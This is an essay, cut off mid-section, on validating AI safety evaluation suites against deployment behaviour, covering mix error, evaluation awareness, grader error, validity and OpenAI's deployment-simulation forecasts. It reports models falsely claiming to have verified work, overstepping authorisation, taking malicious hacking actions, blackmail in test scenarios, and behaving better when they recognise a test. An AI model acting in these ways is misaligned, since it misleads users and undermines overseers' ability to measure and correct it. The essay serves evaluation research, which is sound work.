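# Validating AI Evaluation Suites Against Deployment Behaviour

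## What evaluation suites are meant to predict, and how they are usually checked

Companies that build large language models test each new model before release, usually with an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of prompts, simulated tasks and scoring rules for measuring how a model behaves. They publish the scores in a document called a system card and treat them as evidence of how the model will behave in deployment, when the public or the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a developer cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies, and that how well those proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a research question.

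A release from September 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of deception. In one, OpenAI gave the model coding tasks and counted the final answers that contained misleading statements, such as a false claim to have verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, gave such answers four times as often as Astra. In the other, OpenAI set a task that would normally need a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted the answers that did not mention that the tool was unavailable. Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

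OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to draw out dishonesty, and it warns in the card that the rates should not be expected to match those in production. It also ran both tests without the standing instructions its products use to discourage this kind of deception. The results therefore show that Astra misled less than Sol on these tasks, but not how often the model will tell ChatGPT users that tests passed when it ran none.

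Later that month OpenAI made the opposite decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests. The model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to act beyond what testers had authorised. A developer can hold a model back on such a comparison alone, but to release one it must also believe that the remaining misbehaviour is rare or mild enough for the people who will encounter it, which a comparison with the previous model does not show.

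### The parts of a suite

A suite consists of inputs, an environment, a grader and a summary score. A change to any of them can alter the result even when the model stays the same.

A suite's inputs are its prompts or tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published suites that researchers use to compare models, from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 43.3% included items written by hand, 42.6% reused existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks. Developers deliberately weight their own safety suites towards hard cases. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models answered badly, and warned in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 that the resulting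 error rates do not represent average traffic.

The environment is everything around the prompt, including standing instructions, tools, files and simulated websites. It can greatly affect a model's results. When OpenAI tested its models in mock workplace applications, Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI then added the confirmation policy that users get by default, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, and the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. This reduced Sol's rate from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

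The grader is the person or model that labels each response as acceptable or not. In large suites it is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. When OpenAI compared Anthropic's Claude models with its own on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Claude matched OpenAI's o3 in one scenario once the evaluators accounted for the automatic grader's errors. Even when a grader detects all cheating, the result depends on how the cheating is counted. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are discarded. METR considered none of these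 figures robust.

Finally, a summary score combines many results into one number. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* averaged GPT-5's rate of deceptive actions over 24 environments, so the result depends partly on which environments the designers built. A summary score also depends on its formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, includes R-Judge, on which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The audit found that always answering "unsafe" outscored five of the models, and it advised against relying on the F1 score alone, a common formula that gives no credit for recognising safe cases.

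All this applies to two kinds of measurement. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, separates tests of a model's capabilities, such as whether it can give useful instructions for building a weapon, from tests of its tendencies, such as whether it favours one sex when rating job applications. A single clear success establishes a capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because a better prompt might have succeeded. A tendency is a frequency, so its value depends on which situations are counted. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither rate alone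 describes the model's tendency. Deception raises the same problem, because language models can clearly write false sentences and the open question is how often they deceive, and in which situations.

### Four predictions from one score

People use a suite's score to predict at least four different things:

1. **Ranking**: which of two models behaves better under the same conditions.
2. **Direction**: whether a particular behaviour will become more or less common once the new model replaces the old one.
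3. **Rate**: how often the behaviour will occur, say per 100,000 conversations.
4. **Absence**: that some severe failure will not occur.

Developers seldom say which of these they have in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, is an exception. It scores its forecasts separately for direction, for rate and for whether any important type of misbehaviour appeared that the forecasters were not tracking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call accuracy about rates the most ambitious of these goals, since a forecast that gets the rates right also gets the direction right, but not vice versa.

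A little arithmetic shows why even a ranking may not survive the move from suite to deployment. Sort the situations a model meets into kinds. Let $w_i$ be the share of situations of kind $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model misbehaves in one of them. The overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$r = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

A suite's score is the same sum, but with different shares. Suppose that half of a suite's requests are ordinary and half are tricky, while 99% of real requests are ordinary. Model A misleads the user in 1% of ordinary cases and 20% of tricky ones, and model B does so in 2% and 4%. On the suite, A misleads in 10.5% of cases and B in 3%, so A appears to mislead more than three times as often. In real use, A misleads in 1.19% of cases and B in 2.02%. The suite therefore ranks the models in the wrong order, even though it measured every $p_i$ correctly. Chan notes that understanding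 how test results generalise requires knowing both the conditions the model will meet and how its behaviour there will differ from its behaviour in the test. The second requirement matters when a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, because the $p_i$ may then differ between the test and real use.

Rankings can also disagree between two parts of one benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a benchmark family for AI agents in which entrants' rankings on the public tasks had a correlation of −0.13 with their rankings on the private tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

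Even a correct ranking may not predict how behaviour will change after a release, because it compares models under the same conditions and a release changes more than the model. Users bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and the developer changes the standing instructions and safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from that model to the next, although updates to the instructions make this comparison harder to interpret. An overall ranking can also hide behaviours that change in opposite directions. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had both Sol and Astra produce the next turn. Astra drew fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour (34 against 73) but more for searching for credentials.

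A suite can correctly predict the direction of a change without predicting the rate in deployment. A fourfold fall could be from 4% to 1%, or from four in a million to one in a million, and these call for different decisions about monitoring and warnings. A suite of deliberately hard cases gives little help in estimating the rate, because its designers did not choose the shares $w_i$ to match real use.

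Knowing the rate of common failures does not rule out a rare and severe one either. In the same simulation, the monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. After $n$ independent trials without an event, the true rate may still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate $n$ trials would pass without an event roughly one time in twenty. For 54,218 tasks the limit is about one in 18,000, or 55 per million tasks. This limit holds only if future tasks resemble the sampled ones and the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI makes a similar point about a different test, in which it planted a vulnerable service and Astra never attacked it. It cautions that zero observed attacks does not establish that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

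### Checks on the suite itself

How, then, do evaluators decide whether to trust a suite? Many of the available checks fall into two families.

A distributional check tests whether the inputs in a suite statistically resemble real inputs. In its simple form, an evaluator compares the mix of topics, conversation lengths and languages in the suite with the mix in a sample of real traffic. In a piece on models that work unattended for long stretches, OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect both the distribution and the length of real trajectories, which are the full records of a model's steps on a task.

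A more demanding form uses a classifier to tell examples from the suite apart from real traffic. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference that it can use. OpenAI did something close to this with the simulated coding work. It showed Sol an original trajectory beside a regenerated one and asked which was real. Sol picked the regenerated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. This result depends on Sol's ability to spot differences as well as on the realism of the simulation.

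A consistency check tests whether a suite gives stable scores across reruns, graders and similar items. The easiest check is to rerun the test and report the spread in scores, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

For graders, two people or models label the same responses, and the evaluator computes how far they agree beyond chance. The usual statistic is a kappa,

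$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect from chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Bean and colleagues put their own reviewing through this test: two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and the mean kappa was 0.524, a reminder that experts applying one codebook can differ a good deal.

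Agreement between items is the subtlest of the three. If every question in a suite measures the same property, one underlying dimension should account for which models pass which questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tested this on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and found that several dimensions predicted held-out responses far better than one. A single HarmBench score therefore seems to combine several properties, and two models with equal scores may differ in what they refuse.

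### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced these problems long ago when testing people, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome measured independently of the test. For example, an employer might ask all applicants the same interview questions, score the answers by the same scheme, hire some of the applicants, and a year later compare the hires' scores with their supervisors' ratings. The correlation between the scores and ratings is the interview's validity coefficient. It can be zero even if two interviewers agree on every score.

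*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, treats validity in hiring as an argument that the evidence supports using a test for a particular decision. It recommends reporting what a test adds to a strong existing procedure, and warns against treating old validity coefficients as constants, because researchers have since corrected them. Employers also see job performance only for the people they hired, just as AI developers see public behaviour only for the models they released. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, so nobody will find out how well its test scores would have predicted its behaviour there.

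Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, an interview meant to measure competence may mostly reward confidence. In work with Apollo Research on scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend, OpenAI counted "covert actions", which it defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Construct validity concerns whether that count measures scheming, while predictive validity concerns whether it forecasts anything about ChatGPT, and neither guarantees the other. In Bean and colleagues' review, 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition, such as that of harmlessness, and only 53.4% of all the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

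*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover. Realistic prompts do not ensure accurate results either, since a grader may mislabel the responses.

Evaluators can run distributional and consistency checks before release, using the suite, some models and a sample of past traffic. To check predictive validity, they need to know what the new model did with its users after release. Insurers have the same problem when they set prices from simulated catastrophes. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) states that pre-deployment evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. The central question is how much passing the pre-release checks should raise confidence in a suite's predictions, and for which of the four.

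## How a suite can pass its checks and still predict wrongly

A suite can underestimate a model's rate of misbehaviour several-fold even when its inputs closely resemble real traffic and its scores hardly change between runs. The error in such a forecast has three sources, and the usual checks measure only parts of them.

As before, the overall rate of misbehaviour is a sum over kinds of input $x$, which the evaluator defines by recorded features such as topic, length and available tools. Let $P(x)$ be the share of kind $x$ in real traffic and $Q(x)$ its share in the suite, and let $m_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $m_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the model's rates of misbehaviour on it in each. The overall rates in real use and in the suite are then

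$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,m_{\text{real}}(x), \qquad S = \sum_x Q(x)\,m_{\text{test}}(x)$$

The evaluator never sees $S$ itself, only $\hat S$, the share of responses that the grader marked as bad. To split up the difference between $R$ and $\hat S$, add and subtract the rate that the suite would have if the model behaved in it exactly as in real use, $\sum_x Q(x)\,m_{\text{real}}(x)$. This gives

$$R-\hat S=\underbrace{\sum_x (P-Q)\,m_{\text{real}}}_{\text{mix error}}+\underbrace{\sum_x Q\,(m_{\text{real}}-m_{\text{test}})}_{\text{behaviour gap}}+\underbrace{(S-\hat S)}_{\text{grader error}}$$

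The mix error comes from the suite having situations in different proportions than real use. The behaviour gap appears when the model acts differently in a test than in the same kind of situation in real use. The grader error is the number of bad responses the grader misses minus the number of good ones it flags, as a share of all responses.

A distributional check compares $P$ with $Q$, so it gives evidence about the mix error, but only for the features that the evaluator recorded. It also treats all differences between $P$ and $Q$ alike, while the mix error depends on whether they fall on inputs where the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaved equally often on every kind of input, even a suite of only chess puzzles would have no mix error. Consistency checks do not use real traffic. Rerunning the suite shows how much a score varies by chance. Comparing two graders shows where their mistakes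 differ, but not where they make the same mistake.

### Rare combinations

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a tool fails in a long conversation. Long conversations make up 10% of both real traffic and the suite, as do conversations in which a tool fails. The suite's designers added the two conditions separately, so they coincide in only 1% of its items. In real use they coincide in 5% of conversations, because a long conversation gives tools more chances to fail.

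| Situation | Share of real traffic | Share of suite | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation, tool fails | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Long conversation, tools work | 5% | 9% | 0 |
| Short conversation, tool fails | 5% | 9% | 0 |
| Short conversation, tools work | 85% | 81% | 0 |

The suite's rate is 1% of 2%, or 20 per 100,000, while the real rate is 5% of 2%, or 100 per 100,000. An evaluator who compares the share of long conversations and the share of tool failures separately will find that both match exactly.

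A classifier that considers both features together does little better. Given equal numbers of suite items and real conversations, the best possible classifier using these two features is right 54% of the time, and a trial on 500 examples would miss so small an advantage over chance about half the time. If the best possible classifier is right with probability $a$, the mix error can be as large as $2a-1$. At 54%, that is 8,000 per 100,000. To guarantee an error below 10 per 100,000 from classifier accuracy, an evaluator would have to show that no classifier can exceed 50.005%, and measuring accuracy that precisely would take hundreds of millions of examples.

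The evaluator could compare combinations of features directly, but 30 yes-or-no features already form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The evaluator can't tell which of these matter without knowing where the model fails, which is what the suite was meant to measure. Sampling whole conversations at random from real traffic avoids the problem, because each conversation brings its own combination of features, including features nobody thought to record. But few published benchmarks use random samples. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took items only from data that was easily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

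Developers can also increase the mix error by fixing the failures that a suite contains. Anthropic found that models would take harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage, in invented scenarios. It later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but researchers who explored new simulated deployments found other concerning behaviour. They were searching for failures, so their result does not show how often such behaviour occurs. Still, a good score on the old scenarios now reflects situations that the developer has already worked on, and these make up a larger share of the suite than of the ways a model might go wrong.

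### Recognising the test

Now suppose that the mix is exactly right on every recorded feature. The model misbehaves 1% of the time when it takes a request to be genuine, and 0.1% of the time when it believes that it is in a test. It recognises 90% of the suite's items as tests and wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real conversations. Its rates are then

$$\text{suite: } 0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times1\%=0.19\%$$

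$$\text{real use: } 0.05\times0.1\%+0.95\times1\%=0.955\%$$

The real rate is five times the forecast, and rerunning the suite will produce 0.19% again.

The same effect can make a new model seem better behaved than the old one when it isn't. If the previous model misbehaved at the same two rates and suspected a test equally often in real use, but recognised only half of the suite's items as tests, it would have scored 0.55%. The new model's score is almost two-thirds lower, even though users encounter just as much misbehaviour.

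A model can tell a test from real use even when the inputs match, because they match only on the features the evaluator recorded. The model reads the whole input, which may include cues such as a placeholder email address or a suspiciously tidy folder. If the evaluator included all of this in $x$, the behaviour gap would become mix error, because the same model under the same settings misbehaves equally often on identical inputs. A good enough classifier could then detect the difference. In this example, knowing only whether the model suspected a test would be enough to sort suite items from real conversations correctly 92.5% of the time. A realism check therefore protects against evaluation awareness if its classifier detects the cues the model responds to, but comparing topics and lengths will not protect against it.

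To correct a score for evaluation awareness, an evaluator has to know how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic linked such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. The recognition rate is uncertain too. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

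### Describing a situation and acting in it

Even when a model doesn't suspect a test, it can behave differently in deployment than in a suite if the suite asks about a situation instead of placing the model in it. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that this makes a large class of safety tests unsuitable for judging AI agents. In these tests, a model reads a short description of a scenario and says what it would do, or judges what someone else should do. One item from the benchmark TrustLLM asks the model to imagine it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to a potentially lethal danger and keeping the child safe while following the parents' instructions.

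An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its memory. Anyone who judges an agent by the model's answers assumes that the model will behave consistently with those answers inside the scaffold. For that to be true, behaviour would have to stay the same across four differences that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify.

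- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might state that the company will retire the model tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it will. An agent in that position would receive messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and an email that mentions tomorrow's update. It would have to work out for itself what the email meant.
- **Outputs.** On a questionnaire the model usually picks from a few options. An agent puts together long sequences of commands, each of which may look harmless.
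- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent reacts to the results of its earlier actions.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, and both can change what it does next.

Much of the cited evidence concerns abilities. In one study, a model with access to tools scored 27.3% on a set of time-related questions, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. In another, a simple scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that a scaffold can change what a model can do, but they don't show whether it makes the model more willing to do harm.

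Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

This is good evidence that a model's safe answers in chat do not show that an agent built on it will be safe. The paper's title claims more. None of these findings rules out that answers might understate every agent's rate of misbehaviour but still rank the models correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and the question as open.

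Some of their supporting arguments are weaker. They suggest that developers would have little incentive to build scaffolds if they could infer a scaffold's effects from plain answers. But developers build scaffolds to get work done, so they would build them even if the effects were predictable. They also point out that rewording a question without changing its meaning often changes the answer, so some of the answers must be wrong as predictions of conduct. They doubt that averaging over many wordings would solve this, because behaviours often differ in kind and not just in degree. That reply is fair if the aim is to predict what an agent will do in one particular situation, but less convincing if the aim is to estimate a rate, which is itself an average over many situations.

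Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a way to check whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers would train models to have a known fault and see whether the test detects it across different scaffolds and situations. A test that missed the fault would fail the check, while one that detected it often enough would have at least some construct validity. Even then, its estimate of how often ordinary models misbehave could be wrong. They add that the procedure does not address models that deliberately hide a fault.

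The same problem appears in chat, without any scaffold. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), Luthra had simulated users put delusional claims to language models over many turns. The models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised in isolation, so a single-prompt test of those claims would have missed the problem. When told partway through to be honest, the models pushed back, but within a few turns they were affirming the claims again. Luthra ran most of these interventions on one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so the result may not hold widely.

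In tests of fraud and cybercrime, the UK AI Security Institute got more help from models by breaking a request into harmless-looking queries than by asking directly. The institute judged that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crime overall, so the difference had little practical effect in this case.

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations drawn from its own experience, Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. The company argues for tests longer than a single prompt because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

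Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless alone. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and react to the replies. The whole conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate.

This scoring rule changes the unit of measurement. If a model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, independently at each turn, it will fail 18% of 20-turn conversations. Both rates can describe the same behaviour, so a forecast has to include whether its rate is per turn or per conversation. The model that plays the user is also part of the suite. If it escalates faster or more clumsily than real people do, the longer test will have a mix error of its own.

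### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

Suppose next that the mix is right and the model behaves in the suite just as it does in use, so that only the grader can go wrong. The model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects nine of those ten, and it wrongly flags 0.05% of acceptable responses. Per 100,000 conversations it flags

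$$0.9\times10+0.0005\times99{,}990\approx59$$

The grader labels 99.95% of the responses correctly, but the resulting rate of bad responses is almost six times too high because acceptable responses far outnumber bad ones.

After release, the developer uses the same grader on real traffic and again gets 59. The forecast and the outcome match, but both are wrong. They would nearly match even if the forecast had failed. If the true rate in use had been 20, twice the rate in the suite, the grader would have flagged 68 conversations, and the forecast would have appeared to be off by a factor of 1.15 instead of 2. Predictive validity therefore requires an outcome measured independently of the test.

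A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has noted that model graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also pass a harmful response because it includes a warning. Two graders that both do this will have a high kappa despite the shared error.

Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends validating model graders against human experts. False alarms are easy to check, since a person who reads the 59 flagged responses will find that nine are real failures. Finding the tenth failure is much harder, because it is somewhere among the 99,941 responses that the grader passed.

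An evaluator could instead subtract the expected number of false alarms, but this requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Even with human labels for 200,000 acceptable responses, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.01 percentage points either way. That is 10 conversations per 100,000, the same number in which the model actually misbehaves.

Errors from different sources can also offset each other. In the suite that had too few long conversations with tool failures, the true rate was 20 per 100,000, while the deployment rate was 100. With this grader, false alarms would raise the suite's reported rate to 68. Switching to a perfect grader would then move the forecast from 68 to 20, further from the deployment rate.

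### The ceiling on validity

Psychologists call the stability of a test's scores its reliability, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite their rule that a test must be reliable to be valid. The rule has an exact form. Suppose that an evaluator scores many models on a suite and later measures how each behaves in use. Write a model's suite score as $X=T_X+E_X$, a stable part plus chance error, and its measured outcome as $Y=T_Y+E_Y$. Assume that the chance errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts. The reliability $\rho_X$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T_X$, and $\rho_Y$ is the same for $Y$. Chance errors widen the spread of both measurements but do not make them rise and fall together, so

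$$\text{corr}(X,Y)=\text{corr}(T_X,T_Y)\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$$

If the suite has a reliability of 0.9 and the measurement of real use has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.67. Making the suite perfectly reliable would raise that limit only to 0.71. Improving the reliability of the real-use measurement to 0.8 instead would raise the limit to 0.85. A developer with a fairly stable suite may therefore gain more by studying its traffic than by rerunning its tests.

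The formula gives the maximum correlation, but the actual correlation can be much lower. For example, scoring models by the number of letters in their names would give the same result every time but reveal nothing about their behaviour. A high correlation doesn't ensure accurate rates either. If every model misbehaved in the suite at a tenth of its real rate, the suite would still correlate perfectly with real use. And if the same grader scores both the suite and the traffic, its mistakes affect both $X$ and $Y$, which breaks the assumption about chance errors. A grader biased against one model's style will mark that model down in both places, and the scores will correlate even if the behaviour does not.

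Making a test more realistic can make it less reliable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a full system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. A developer who replaces a questionnaire with a simulation of agents at work may therefore narrow the behaviour gap but also lower the ceiling. The developer can raise the ceiling again by paying for more runs of the simulation, but could not have closed the behaviour gap by repeating the questionnaire.

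### Whether the suite counts the right thing

If the definition of misbehaviour is wrong, all three errors can be zero and the suite will accurately predict something that hardly matters. Anthropic gives the example of refusal rates. As Ryan reports, a model that refused every question about suicide and self-harm could score well on a refusal test while failing to support people in crisis or direct them to human help. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance accompanying a grant programme, therefore asks researchers to count both harm and needless refusal as failures.

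Bean and colleagues show that benchmark makers seldom check such things. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six conferences for language model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure. In 61.2% of cases that property combined several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend scoring each ability separately.

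In the review, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Of the papers, 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting, which is the closest most of this work comes to testing predictive validity. The review covers published research, and alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of it, so developers' private safety suites may be better or worse.

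Larger models do better at most tasks, so benchmark scores tend to agree whatever the benchmarks measure. Two reasoning tests that rank models alike may therefore not both be measuring reasoning, which weakens comparison with similar benchmarks as a check on a suite. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of size and capability using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. Kearns fitted a latent factor model, a method from psychology that explains scores by a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error. It leaves out model size, and its dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size. Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, compress many scores into a few capability figures and predict new scores from those. They leave out measurement error, and their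 main component also tracked size.

Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the latent factor and scaling-law approaches. In it, a model's size influences its capabilities, which produce its scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that reward simplicity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method. This tested how well it predicts benchmark scores, not behaviour in use. The test also concerned capabilities, so it does not show that the method would work for tendencies such as deception.

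Averaging scores across benchmarks cancels errors that are independent of one another, but not an influence that all the benchmarks share. This limits Kearns's further argument that, by the law of large numbers, many flawed benchmarks should together give a better estimate than any one of them, because in Kearns's own results model size influences all the benchmarks. Similarly, averaging the scores of ten safety suites will not remove the error if they all rely on single prompts, use the same model as grader or contain clues that the tested model recognises.

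## Forecasts made before release and scored against production traffic

A developer can check how well its tests predict deployment behaviour by forecasting how often a model will misbehave, then counting how often it does after release. OpenAI did this with its GPT-5 models, and Williams and colleagues reported the results in the fullest public test so far of a safety evaluation's predictive validity. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

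Their method, deployment simulation, replays the openings of real conversations to a new model and measures its replies. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier version in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, and the larger study refined the misalignment categories from that post.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

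1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and record the share of bad replies as the forecast.
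5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Sampling whole conversations at random largely avoids the problem of rare combinations. But each simulation covers only one reply, so it can miss faults that develop as the user and the model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

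The forecast and the outcome both drew only on users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Both also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from outside software that calls the models directly. Agreement between them is therefore no evidence about the excluded traffic. And because GPT-5 Thinking graded both, comparing them cannot reveal mistakes that it makes in both sets of grades.

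### Scoring a forecast of rare events

The study mostly reports factor error, the ratio of the predicted to the actual rate or its inverse, whichever is larger. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have a factor error of 2. A category with no bad replies would make the ratio infinite, so the researchers estimate each rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, where $K$ is the number of bad replies among $N$.

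For their formal tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count is under a forecast $p$:

$$L(p)=-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

A lower loss is better. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the rate they believe. If the true rate is $\theta$, the expected loss is $-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=\theta$.

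Factor error and log-likelihood weigh errors differently. Under log-likelihood, when the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 20 adds about 1.6 times as much expected loss as a forecast of 5, although both are off by a factor of 2. The same factor error also adds about a hundred times as much loss when the true rate is 200 per 100,000 as when it is 2. Williams and colleagues write that they care more about large ratios than about absolute differences, but chose log-likelihood because factor error does not lend itself to statistical testing. Their formal tests therefore depend mainly on the most common faults, even though a rare one may matter more.

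The team compared the simulation with two baseline forecasts. One assumes that each fault will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. To turn scores on these prompts into rates, the team fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores to their fault rates in production. This baseline covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

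### Which way the rates moved

Both the simulation and the difficult prompts could predict a direction in 27 cases, covering nine categories over three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

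Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were in the extremism category, where neither the old model nor the new one ever failed, so the prompts gave no direction of change. The simulation had no advantage in the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller. It got 8 of them right, and the difficult prompts got 9.

The simulation predicts the direction of change well partly because the team replays conversations to both the old and the new model and compares the two simulations. Any constant bias in the set-up then cancels out.

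Still, 13 cases are too few to show that the simulation forecasts better than a simple rule, which is to predict that each category will reverse its last move. The rule applies to eight of the 13 cases, since the first change of model has no earlier move to reverse. It gets seven of the eight right, as many as the simulation. However, the rule was chosen with hindsight, and these results don't justify adopting it.

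Counting only the large changes is also a problem because a developer can't identify them before release and sees only the predicted changes. By the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is a good result, and it is more relevant to a release decision than the 92%.

### How common each fault was

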